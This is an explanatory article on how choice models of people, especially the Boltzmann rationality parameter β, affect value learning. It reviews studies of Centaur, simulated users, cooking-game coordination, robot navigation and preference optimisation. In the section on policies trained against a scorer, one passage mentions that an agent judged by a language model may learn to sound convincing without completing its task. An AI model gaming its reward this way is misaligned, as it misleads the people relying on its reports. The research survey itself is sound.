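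A β of 1 also gives the Stochastic teacher different error rates in different tasks, because the benchmark multiplies β by the total reward of a clip. If one clip's reward is higher by 0.1 per step, a teacher comparing 10-step clips errs 27% of the time, and one comparing 50-step clips errs 0.7%. To compare results across tasks, we need the teacher's error rate as well as β.

Later work still uses these teachers. *RIME* (2024), for example, takes its Oracle, Equal and Mistake teachers from B-Pref. But each B-Pref teacher is equally consistent under every reward function, so an algorithm could pass every test and still fail when β depends on the teacher's reward function. Lee and colleagues note that it would be easy to build teachers with several faults at once. Researchers could add a varying β in the same way.

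### Testing a model in new situations

A model can do well on new people because it has learned the experiment rather than the people. Binz and colleagues therefore also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data, where it again had the best scores:

| What was new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
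| The number of options (three instead of two) | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The second test is easier than it looks, because the training data included similar experiments with more than three options. The cognitive model was also a weak competitor, since an even guess among three options scores 1.10. *Nature* published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), and critics soon tried changing the situation in other ways.

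Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur fitted people best and removed information that it should have needed. One version deleted the instructions, another deleted everything except the participant's choices, and a third replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur did worse in all three versions than with the original text. It still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two of the four when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on statistical cues, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate answers, and doesn't really understand the task.

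The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than the other two versions. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the text still included the participant's earlier choices. After a few choices other than J, a good predictor should no longer predict that the participant will follow the instruction. The result with only the choices is harder to explain away, because a model that predicts well without information about the options can't be using what the person thinks of them.

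*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found the same advantage without a task. When the researchers kept the task and removed the history of choices instead, Centaur did worse than the cognitive models on some tasks. Burr, whom Live Science asked about Liu and Ding's study, thinks four tasks are too few to refute the wider programme but enough to shift the burden of proof.

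Another test is to change the meaning of a question while changing very little of its text. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, did this with 30 descriptions of moral or immoral acts, which 374 people rated from −4 to 4. In a description of somebody cutting off an elder's beard, they changed "to shame him" to "to shave him". People's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82.

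Across all 30 descriptions, the new wording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and Centaur's by 1.25. The correlation between Centaur's ratings and people's fell from 0.99 to 0.61. Llama's correlation fell to 0.64, so training on millions of human choices made no visible difference here. Testing only the original wording would have made all the models look nearly perfect.

The last kind of test lets the model act by itself. When Centaur predicts a participant's next choice, it can see all their earlier choices. Namazova and colleagues instead fed Centaur its own choices. In one task, one option pays off 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the two swap after 50 rounds. People switch to the better option a few rounds later. Centaur switched less clearly than Llama, although it had predicted choices better, and in some runs it never switched at all. (The choices it had to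 predict in this task came from a standard learning model with β = 2.5, not from people.)

Namazova and colleagues give the example of a model that repeats the last choice most of the time. It predicts most rounds correctly because people rarely switch, but it does not respond to rewards and would not reveal which option anyone prefers.

The two teams disagree about one task. Binz and colleagues let Centaur act by itself in an experiment about exploring unfamiliar options, and reported that it did about as well as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues ran essentially the same experiment but looked at how often Centaur picked the better option, and found that it did not respond as people do to having more rounds left. A model can evidently match people on one summary of their behaviour but not on another, so it is best to choose the summaries before running the test.

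Centaur may still be useful for research. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories from Centaur's simulated choices. The researchers then tested the theories on ten human experiments and report that such theories can carry over to people. But value learning faces a more basic problem. Centaur outputs choice probabilities and has no separate reward function, so we would still have to assume a choice model to learn from it what people want. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) raises this problem in general terms by calling Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

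### Comparing simulated users with real ones

Developers increasingly test AI agents with language models that play the user. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) described direct comparisons between such simulators and real users as scarce. Two larger comparisons followed in 2026, both based on τ-bench, a test in which an agent must help a customer with tasks such as returning an item or booking a flight.

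In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups. Each person played the customer in four of 18 shopping tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on the agent's success rate over five runs with simulated users (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). They then measured the average gap between these rates and the agent's success rates with real people.

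For Americans who speak Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost the same as the 50% it averaged with simulated users. The average gap at each level was 11.7 points, but errors in opposite directions cancelled out in the overall average. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the average gap was 20.3 points. A developer would have missed most of the first group's error by checking only the overall average, and the second group's larger error by testing only the first group.

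Some of the gap is an artefact of the design. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will fail all five runs 33% of the time, so some tasks at the 0% level were probably easier than they looked. This may partly explain why the agent succeeded with 30.8% of real Americans at that level. It doesn't explain why the agent succeeded with only 39.0% at the 60% level, or why the two dialect groups differ.

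Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. Their index averages six scores from 0 to 100 that compare how users communicate, give information, ask for clarification and react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0. Simulators were too cooperative, gave complete information too early, and tried something else instead of complaining when the agent made a mistake. This made the agent look more successful than it was with people. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

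The separate scores are more useful than the index. With GPT-4o as the user, the agent's success rates were off by 9.6 points on average, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. But GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. GPT-4o may therefore be good enough for estimating how often an agent succeeds but useless for studying how customers talk.

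*What Would GPT Click* (2026) found significant differences between where people and simulated participants click in real apps, websites and graphs. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tests whether simulated users follow their task instructions, for example by not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it, rather than whether they behave like people.

In both τ-bench studies, people played customers with goals the researchers had given them. This makes it possible to check whether the agent did the right thing, but it doesn't show how consistently people pursue their own preferences.

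### A test plan for a model with one β

Suppose the streaming service assumes β = 1 for every choice and wants to know whether it can trust its ranking of songs and films. It could proceed as follows:

1. Run its own learning system on the simulated customers in the earlier table, with as many choices as a real customer makes. If the first row comes out wrong, the service has to fix that before it tests anything on people.
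2. Measure β where the values are known. The service gives 100 people an assigned taste and asks each of them one question about songs and one about films, with the better answer worth 1 more point. If β is 1 for songs and 3 for films, about 73 people will pick the better song and 95 the better film. The difference is about 4.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.
3. Compare models on new people who answer the same kind of questions. Assuming β = 1 for everything scores 0.47, the best single β (1.67) scores 0.44, and a separate β for each topic scores 0.39. The best single β predicts 84% for both topics, which is right on average but 11 points too high for songs and 11 too low for films.
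4. Repeat this for groups of customers, such as those who name crime or comedy as their favourite genre in a survey. Each group needs about as many people as the whole test did in step 2.
5. Change the order of the menu, reword the descriptions and add a third option, then score the old model on the new choices without refitting it.
6. Ask customers directly whether they would rather have better songs or better films.

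The last step is necessary because the people in steps 2 to 4 answer with assigned tastes, not their own. From the gains it infers in the third row of the table, the service predicts that 73% of such customers will ask for better films. But most will ask for better songs if their β for this question is above 0.

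## How can a policy trained against a human model be tested?

A human model that predicts people well can still lead to a bad policy, because training the policy changes which of the model's errors matter. Suppose a kitchen robot trains against a model fitted to 1,000 recorded encounters between people. In two of them, somebody walked straight at another person in a doorway, and the other person stepped aside, so the model predicts that people always step aside in this situation. If people actually step aside only half the time, the model is wrong about 0.2% of the recorded situations, which hardly affects its held-out score. But walking straight through is the fastest route if everybody steps aside, so the robot learns to do it at every doorway. The situation that was rare in the data is now common, and the robot runs into somebody half the time.

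Optimisation leads to overestimated values even if the model's errors are unbiased. Suppose a policy can choose between 100 plans that are all worth 0, and the model misjudges each plan by a random amount, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average out to roughly 0, but the policy picks the plan that the model overrates most. That plan has a predicted value of about 2.5 and an actual value of 0. With only ten plans, the predicted value would be about 1.5, so searching more plans makes the overestimate larger.

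A policy can also learn to exploit a model that scores it. *LOGIGEN* (2026) warns that if a language model judges an agent's conversations during training, the agent may learn to sound convincing without reliably completing the task. Its method instead checks whether a database ends up in the correct state.

### The cooking game

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) points out that training a policy to do as well as possible with an imitation of people is optimal if the imitation is perfect. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the imitation is imperfect in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). In their game, two cooks share a small kitchen and earn 20 points as a team for each soup they serve. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and put it in a dish. Both players have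 the same goal, which the agent knows, so the agent can only be wrong about how its partner behaves.

The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and split them into two halves. They trained one neural network to imitate the players in the first half and used it as a practice partner. They trained a second network to imitate the players in the other half and kept it for testing. They compared an agent trained with the first network to agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a small population of other agents. They also trained a "gold standard" agent with the test network itself, to measure how many points the others lost by having the wrong model.

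The agents trained without human data did very well with each other and much worse with the test partner. They struggled to match even an imitator, which copies people without trying to earn points. The agent that had practised with an imitator did much better and came closer to the gold standard. One of the agents trained with copies of itself used only the upper of two pots. When its partner filled the lower pot, the agent stood waiting for someone to serve soup from the upper one.

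A planning algorithm was more sensitive to errors in the model. It did well when given an exact model of the test partner. When it planned using the other imitator as its model, it often got stuck in a loop with the test partner for the rest of the game and earned little or no reward. The loops persisted because the researchers had removed all randomness from the imitators to make planning feasible.

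Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one of three agents. The agent that had practised with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and about as high as the best alternative in the other two. Overall, it did significantly better than the agent trained with copies of itself (p = 0.01) and the one trained in a population (p < 0.01). Its advantage was smaller than with the simulated partner, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people adapt. Players learned, for example, to keep out of the way of an agent that always took the same route, which the simulated partner couldn't do.

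The analysis excluded 41 games. In some of these the person did nothing or the game ended early, and in others the person mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see when it would break. With these games included, the advantage over the agent trained with copies of itself was no longer quite significant (p = 0.06). Excluding them makes sense when comparing how well the agents cooperate with people who are trying to cooperate, but some users of a deployed system will also push it to its limits.

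The result doesn't prove that the practice partner has to resemble a person. The imitators behaved more randomly than the other agents, so practising with one may simply have exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but later results make it more plausible. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) trained an agent with a population of self-trained agents and their earlier versions. It scored significantly higher with new human partners than an agent that had practised with an imitator did. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) varied the kitchen instead of the partner, which worked better with people than training in a population did. A policy's success with people is therefore weak evidence that its human model was accurate.

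### Unit tests for rare situations

An average score can hide failures that come up rarely. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write down an unusual input together with the output it should produce. Each of their tests places an agent in a kitchen where any sensible cook would know what to do. There are three kinds:

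| What is unusual | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | A finished soup is standing on the counter | Pick it up and serve it |
| The partner | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
| The partner, but only the past shows it | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

The researchers tested agents in four new kitchens, with several starting positions for each kind of situation. For comparison, they measured each agent's average reward with 20 simulated partners it had not trained with. Half of these partners were imitators, and the rest were hand-designed planners with human-like flaws, such as pausing to think or looking only a few tasks ahead.

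None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A planner with its abilities set to the maximum passed 86% of the first kind of test, 95% of the second and 75% of the third, so the tests were not unreasonably hard.

The best imitators themselves passed only 21% of the tests with unusual situations, compared with 81% for planners fitted to human games. Their average rewards were much closer, at 71.8 for the imitators and 77.7 for the planners. A person is unlikely to leave a finished soup on the counter, so an agent that practises with an imitator gets misleading practice in the situations that the recorded games did not cover.

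Test scores and average reward also led to different conclusions about how to train an agent. In one variant, each practice game began in the middle of a recorded game between people instead of at the usual starting position. This raised test scores in nearly every category, but the average reward stayed the same for agents that practised with imitators and fell for those that practised with planners. A designer who looked only at the average reward would have rejected the change.

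Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not prove that an agent is robust, since the tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. They also left out situations where the right response was unclear. If the partner is empty-handed, for example, the agent could fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on what the partner prefers to do. This is a serious gap for value learning, where the right response usually depends on what the person prefers.

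### Testing with a different human model

The easiest general test is to score the policy with a human model it did not train on. Scoring it with the training model can be badly misleading. In the recommender study, one policy's estimated total was more than twice the true total.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that such tests predict what happens with people. The researchers trained copies of a small language model by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had written to chatbots. Other language models scored the conversations, and these scores were the reward.

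The assistant trained with the role-player came to earn higher rewards with it. But when 283 people compared the assistants, it won only 50.6% of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1%. Swapping the simulators showed the same problem without human participants. The assistant trained with the role-player did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with role-players.

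Using a larger language model as the role-player did not help, but increasing the size of the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the resulting assistant's win rate over the original from 68.4% to 75.0% on a benchmark of real users' requests.

These results are surprising because Zhou and colleagues found that simulators fine-tuned to imitate people ranked below most others. But the tasks were different: Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers had to follow complicated instructions, which the fine-tuned models did badly, while Suh and colleagues' users had open-ended conversations. A ranking of simulators for one purpose may not hold for another, so it makes sense to judge a simulator by the policies it produces, as Suh and colleagues propose.

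*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found a similar dependence on the training partner. The researchers trained one agent with a small language model as the customer and another with a larger one. After four passes through the tasks, each agent outscored the other when tested with the model it had trained with, by 3.9 points for the small model and 8.8 for the large one. They trained each agent only once, so the exact numbers mean little, but a test with only one of the customer models would have favored the agent trained with that model.

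A held-out model is useful only if its errors differ from those of the training model. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the two imitators learned from different games, but neither could adapt to its partner, so the test could not show how much adaptation matters. A policy can also score better because its practice partners happen to resemble the test partners. Knott and colleagues found that practising with a mixture of imitators and planners raised the average reward but not the overall test scores. They think the reward probably rose because the held-out partners were the same kind of mixture.

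### Varying β and the choice rule

To find out how much a wrong β would hurt a policy, a designer can keep the policy fixed, change how the simulated users choose, and plot the true value of what they end up with. Suppose an assistant can offer a menu of two films, one worth 1 to the user and the other worth 0, without knowing which is which. Or it can put on a third film, which is worth 0.8 to everybody. An assistant trained on simulated users with β = 3 will offer the menu, because it expects them to pick the better film 95% of the time. This is what the menu is really worth if users choose differently:

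| How users choose | Value of the menu |
|---|---|
| β = 3, as assumed | 0.95 |
| β = 2 | 0.88 |
| β = 1 | 0.73 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.62 |
| They pick the first film half the time, otherwise β = 3 | 0.73 |
| β = 4 for crime fans and 0.5 for comedy fans, in equal numbers | 0.80 |

The menu is better than the third film when β is above about 1.4, so a designer who is confident that β is at least 2 doesn't need to measure it more precisely.

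The fifth row, where the menu order is random, shows why the choice rule should vary too. These users have the assumed β whenever they compare the films, but they would still be better off with the third film. In the last row, the menu and the third film are equally good on average, but the menu is worth 0.98 to crime fans and 0.62 to comedy fans. The designer would see this difference only by plotting the value separately for each preference.

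The cooking studies did not include such a sweep. The closest is Knott and colleagues' set of planners, whose β for choosing the shortest path was between 1 and 20. But the planners' other traits also varied, so the results do not show what β contributed.

A sweep covers only the choice rules someone included, and it cannot show which of them describes real users. Its scores must also use the values that the designer gave the simulated users. If they used values the assistant inferred from the users' choices, a wrong β would distort the score as well as the policy.

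### Searching for a human model that breaks the policy

A designer can look for the smallest change in behaviour that makes the policy fail, instead of trying a list of rules, and then check whether the data make that change implausible. The menu stops being the better choice when users pick the better film 80% of the time instead of 95%. If users picked the better film in 95 of 100 recorded choices, a true rate of 80% is implausible, but if they picked it in five out of five, 80% is quite possible, because a user with that rate gets all five right 33% of the time.

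More complicated behaviour requires an automated search, which must limit what the partner can do. Knott and colleagues point out that an unrestricted partner could stand in front of the serving counter and prevent any agent from earning points.

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, solved this by adding a reward for natural behaviour to the search. Their simulated robot arm scratched an itch for a seated person, and it succeeded almost every time with the simulated person it had trained with. They then trained a second simulated person to make the robot fail while moving like the first. A neural network judged the resemblance by trying to tell the two apart. Changing the weight on resemblance produced a curve of how badly the robot can fail at each level of naturalness. They found many failures even with simulated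 people whose movements the network attributed to the original person 40% to 80% of the time.

Eight people with no experience of the robot then used it in virtual reality, and one of the researchers tried to make it fail. The search had found worse failures than any of them caused at the same level of naturalness. Further training on the failures from the search reduced the area under the curve (lower is better) from 0.63 to 0.47, and the robot still succeeded every time with the original simulated person. An existing method that varied the simulated person during training reduced the area only to 0.58 and lowered the success rate to 83%. But the comparison gives the first method an advantage, because the same kind of search supplied its training examples and scored the result.

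The search can miss failures for several reasons. It measures naturalness by comparison with a simulated person, so it may overlook things that real people often do. The network evaluates each moment without memory of earlier ones, so failures that depend on timing are harder to find. Training a simulated person also involves chance, so a search that finds no failures doesn't prove that there are none.

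### Trials with people

A trial with real people needs no human model, but it can easily miss rare failures. If a policy fails for 1% of users, a trial with 60 people has a 55% chance of including none of them. Differences between people also make the results noisy. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness with human partners, but switched to unit tests because measuring it that way would have required a huge number of players. Even with 283 people, Suh and colleagues could measure win rates only to within about four percentage points.

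Short trials can also mislead because people's behaviour changes with experience. The cooks who learned to work around an awkward agent did so within a single game. Over months, people might compensate for more of a policy's faults, or start to rely on the policy in situations the trial never covered.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. The smaller set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks, and researchers should report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. The success rates may well change. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people, compared with up to 77.8% with simulated users.

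The trial should also ask people whether they got what they wanted. Zhou and colleagues' benchmark automatically marks each task as a success or failure by checking the final state of a database. People thought that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of those marked as successes. A policy trained to pass the automatic check could therefore keep its high score in a trial with real people and still leave many of them dissatisfied.

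## What makes value learning less sensitive to a wrong choice model?

A β fitted in advance, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration phase, stays accurate only while people behave as they did during the fitting. A robot can instead keep revising β as it watches a person. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops this method for a small four-rotor drone. The drone uses the Boltzmann rule to predict where a person will walk, but β represents confidence in the model rather than a trait of the person. If the person does something to which the model gave a low probability, β falls, the predictions spread out, and the drone gives the person more room.

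### β as confidence in the model

Suppose a person can step straight towards a door, which is worth 1, or to the left or right, which is worth 0. The robot considers only β = 3 and β = 0.1, and starts with a 50% probability for each. With β = 3, the person steps straight ahead 91% of the time and to each side 4.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the figures are 36% and 32%. After each step, the robot multiplies the probability of each β by the probability that this β gave to the step, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

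| What the robot has seen | Probability that β = 3 | Predicted chance that the next step is to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 18% |
| Three steps straight ahead | 94% | 6% |
| Then one step to the left | 70% | 13% |
| Then another step to the left | 25% | 25% |

Fisac and colleagues use about ten values of β. Between updates they move the probabilities of these values slightly back towards being equal, so that old steps count for less. The drone rejects any point on its route where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%.

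The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which either revised β or kept it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a goal that the drone knew about, all three versions did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the version that revised β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal missing from the drone's list, all three kept similar distances, but the version that revised β was several seconds faster.

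Surprisingly, the drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people, even though it relied on its model least. This may be because somebody who steps at random mostly stays near the same spot, so the drone predicted that people would not get far.

A low β spreads the robot's predictions over more actions but doesn't make them correct. After the second step to the left in the table, the robot gives a 25% chance to a step to the right, although the person has never gone that way. Even if it were certain that β = 0.1, it would give only a 0.35% chance to five steps to the left in a row. This is below the 1% threshold, so the robot might plan a route through the place the person is heading for. Constant replanning reduces this danger, and Fisac and colleagues rely on it because their method tends to underestimate the collision risk.

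The approach has a bigger drawback for value learning. The person's detour is evidence that they want to avoid something on the floor, but a robot that only lowers β treats it as noise.

Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, revise estimates of β and the person's goal together. A graphics processor can update the predictions for one person 125 times a second. They tested a wheeled robot in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres with up to five people. At first the robot moved too cautiously, because the predictions filled most of the free space. The researchers solved this by ruling out fast movements for anyone standing still, which brings back an assumption about people that may be wrong. The robot also had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the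 model and the people. People also often changed course in response to the robot, which the model does not allow for.

### Learning the choice rule from menus

Changing β does not help if the choice rule has the wrong shape. LCM4Rec, a method by Krause and Oosterhuis, instead learns the distribution of the random errors, which it models as a weighted average of five S-shaped curves. It fits the curves and the users' tastes together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

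Menus with more than two options help show which rule people follow. Krause and Oosterhuis compare the Boltzmann rule with the exponomial model, whose errors have a long tail on the low side. For two items worth 3 and 1, both predict that people pick the better one 88.1% of the time. If we add an item worth 2, both predict that people pick it 24.5% of the time, but the Boltzmann rule predicts 9.0% for the worst item and the exponomial model predicts 5.3%.

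In their main test, 500 simulated users each made up to 500 choices from random menus of four items. The researchers then predicted what the users would pick if they could choose from all the items in the test set at once. These are the KL divergences between the true and predicted probabilities, where lower is better:

| True distribution of the errors | Boltzmann rule | Exponomial model | Learned rule |
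|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.028 | 7.952 | 0.085 |
| Exponential, with a long tail on the low side | 1.491 | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Two separate peaks | 1.108 | 0.625 | 0.337 |

The learned rule did slightly worse than whichever standard model was correct, and better than both when neither was. But all three methods ranked the items almost perfectly in every case, so a service that only needs a ranking would have gained nothing from the learned rule here.

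Uneven menus distorted the rankings. Krause and Oosterhuis showed 25 items only alongside the most popular fifth of all items, or only alongside the least popular fifth. Ideally, this would not affect the 25 items' ranks, but with exponential errors it shifted them by an average of 6.4 places under the Boltzmann rule, 2.0 under the exponomial model and 1.6 under the learned rule.

Krause and Oosterhuis note that flexible methods typically need more data than methods with a fixed rule, and few real services have 500 choices from each user. Their method also assumes that errors are independent and come from a single distribution, so it cannot reproduce the split between the pony and the two bicycles, or learn that a customer picks films more carefully than songs.

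### Why behaviour alone is not enough

A more ambitious approach is to learn everything that connects a person's preferences to their behaviour, including their biases. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour. Suppose we know exactly what a guest would do in every situation, and they always take tea. There are at least three explanations:

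- The guest likes tea and picks what they like.
- The guest dislikes tea and picks what they dislike.
- The guest has no preferences and takes tea out of habit.

All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing the guest for longer cannot tell us which is right. Every reward function fits the behaviour if we combine it with a suitable planner. The Boltzmann formula has a limited form of this problem, because reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

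When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward function and the planner. Turning the sensible explanation into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs, so the two programs are about equally long. The habit explanation is close to the shortest possible, because it contains little beyond the behaviour, which every explanation has to reproduce.

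They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the habit explanation. A full account of a person's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number changes what that person will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann consider such languages unreasonable and exclude them, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

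Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) do not conclude that value learning is hopeless. People often agree about what somebody else wants, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. A value learning system needs some of what the paper calls "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

### Learning biases with extra assumptions

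In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested two sets of such assumptions. They trained a neural network as the planner, which takes a map and a reward function and outputs behaviour. To infer a person's reward function, they kept the trained network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the output matched what the person did.

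The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards. One kind planned perfectly, three were short-sighted in different ways, one overestimated how reliably its moves would work, and one underestimated it. Each kind had two versions, one that always took the best action according to its plan and one with Boltzmann noise.

Under both sets of assumptions, a person plans in the same way on similar grids. In one, the system is also given the true rewards on 7,000 of the 8,000 grids and learns the planner from those. In the other, it is given no rewards, but people are assumed to be close to optimal. The system first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and its estimates of the rewards together.

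The researchers planned with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward this earned. These are the averages over the six kinds of people:

| How the system modelled people | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 87% | 47% |
| Network trained to follow the Boltzmann rule | 75% | 85% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
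| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm instead of a network | 96% | 48% |

In each column, learning the planner roughly matched or slightly beat the better of the two fixed assumptions. Its main advantage is that the designer does not have to know in advance whether people are noisy. The near-optimal start was essential, because without it the last of the learned networks earned only 2.6%. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since the method then had no way to distinguish a person who seeks rewards from one who avoids them.

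The last row shows that an exact algorithm did better than the network with all six kinds of noise-free people, even though it ignored the biases that five of them had. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from planning approximately was much larger than the benefit from learning the biases. They expected better networks to reduce this loss, but those networks would still need the assumptions. They consider it a strong assumption that people plan the same way in every task, because a person's biases may differ between tasks.

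### Using response times

How long people take to choose is another source of information. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's evidence for one option or the other accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold. People therefore tend to decide faster when the options differ more in value.

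Sun and colleagues trained models to predict a new person's choices from a few examples. In a data set of 42 people choosing between gambles on food, they gave GPT-2, an early language model, 16 examples per person. For people unlike those in training, it predicted 63.1% of choices correctly without response times and 70.5% with them. In simulated data, adding response times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for people unlike those in training, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for people like those in training.

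Response times could also help to separate β from the strength of a preference. A careful person waits for more evidence, so their threshold is higher. If the random fluctuations always have a standard size, β is twice the threshold. Counting a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1, the model implies

average choice / average time = gap in value / threshold

The choice frequencies reveal the threshold multiplied by the gap. Multiplying the two results cancels the threshold and leaves the square of the gap.

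The streaming service wrongly ranked films above songs because the customer chose films more carefully. Under the drift-diffusion model, this customer takes about seven times as long to choose between films as between songs. Combining the choices with these times gives the correct gains of 2 for songs and 1 for films.

Sun and colleagues did not test this, and their formula assumes one fixed threshold. It would give 2 for songs and 0.33 for films, which is the right order but understates the gain from films. They also warn that response times can be hard to measure reliably. For example, a slow choice between written answers may only mean that the answers were long.

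### Training language models with fewer assumptions

The Bradley–Terry model uses a specific S-shaped curve, called the link function, to convert a difference in reward into a probability, and β sets the curve's steepness. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) trains a policy without assuming any particular curve. As in DPO, the policy implies how much better one answer is than another, and the method can learn from the comparisons how the probability that an answer is preferred depends on that difference. Kallus proves convergence guarantees that hold for any link function and reports experiments that support them.

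Kallus also limits how far the policy may diverge from a starting point, rather than weighing reward against a penalty. As with any fixed limit, a constant error in β should be harmless. But a single curve still has to fit all the comparisons, which is impossible if annotators are more consistent on factual questions than on questions of tone.

*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) protects against a wrong preference model with a statistical technique that combines two estimates. Suppose a new chatbot always gives detailed answers, while the old one did so half the time. A preference model predicts that detailed answers win 60% of comparisons, but in the records they won 75%. The method adds the weighted average error on the recorded comparisons to the predicted 60%. Detailed answers make up only half of the records, so their errors get a weight of 2. The correction is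 0.5 × 2 × 15 = 15 points, which raises the estimate to the correct 75%.

If the designer wrongly believes that the old chatbot gave detailed answers only 40% of the time, the weight becomes 2.5 and the estimate rises to 79%. But if the preference model had been right, the average error would have been zero, so the wrong weight would have done no harm. The estimate is therefore correct if either the preference model or the description of the old chatbot is correct, though not necessarily if both are wrong. The paper reports that the method was robust to each kind of error in experiments, and proves a smaller upper bound on its loss than for DPO or standard training with a reward model.

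Even an accurate win rate doesn't measure how much people benefit. When a minority of annotators who choose consistently outvotes a majority who choose carelessly, a method that estimates the win rate perfectly will favour the minority's answer.

### Acting cautiously on the result

A system can also leave β uncertain and average over its possible values, as Fisac and colleagues do for their predictions. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee 88% of the time, and an assistant considers β = 1 and β = 4 equally likely. The gain from switching to tea is 2 if β = 1 and 0.5 if β = 4, so the average is 1.25. The true gain in the earlier example was 1, so an assistant using this average rightly refuses to fetch the tea when fetching it brings a loss of 1.5, and rightly fetches it when the loss is 0.6.

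But averaging is not always cautious. If the assistant also gives a 10% probability to β = 0.1, under which the gain would be 20, the average rises to 3.1. It would then fetch the tea even if doing so subtracted 3 from the reward. Observing more choices between tea and coffee would not correct this. Very low values of β therefore need a good justification when the size of the reward is not fixed, even though a low β is often the safer guess when it is.

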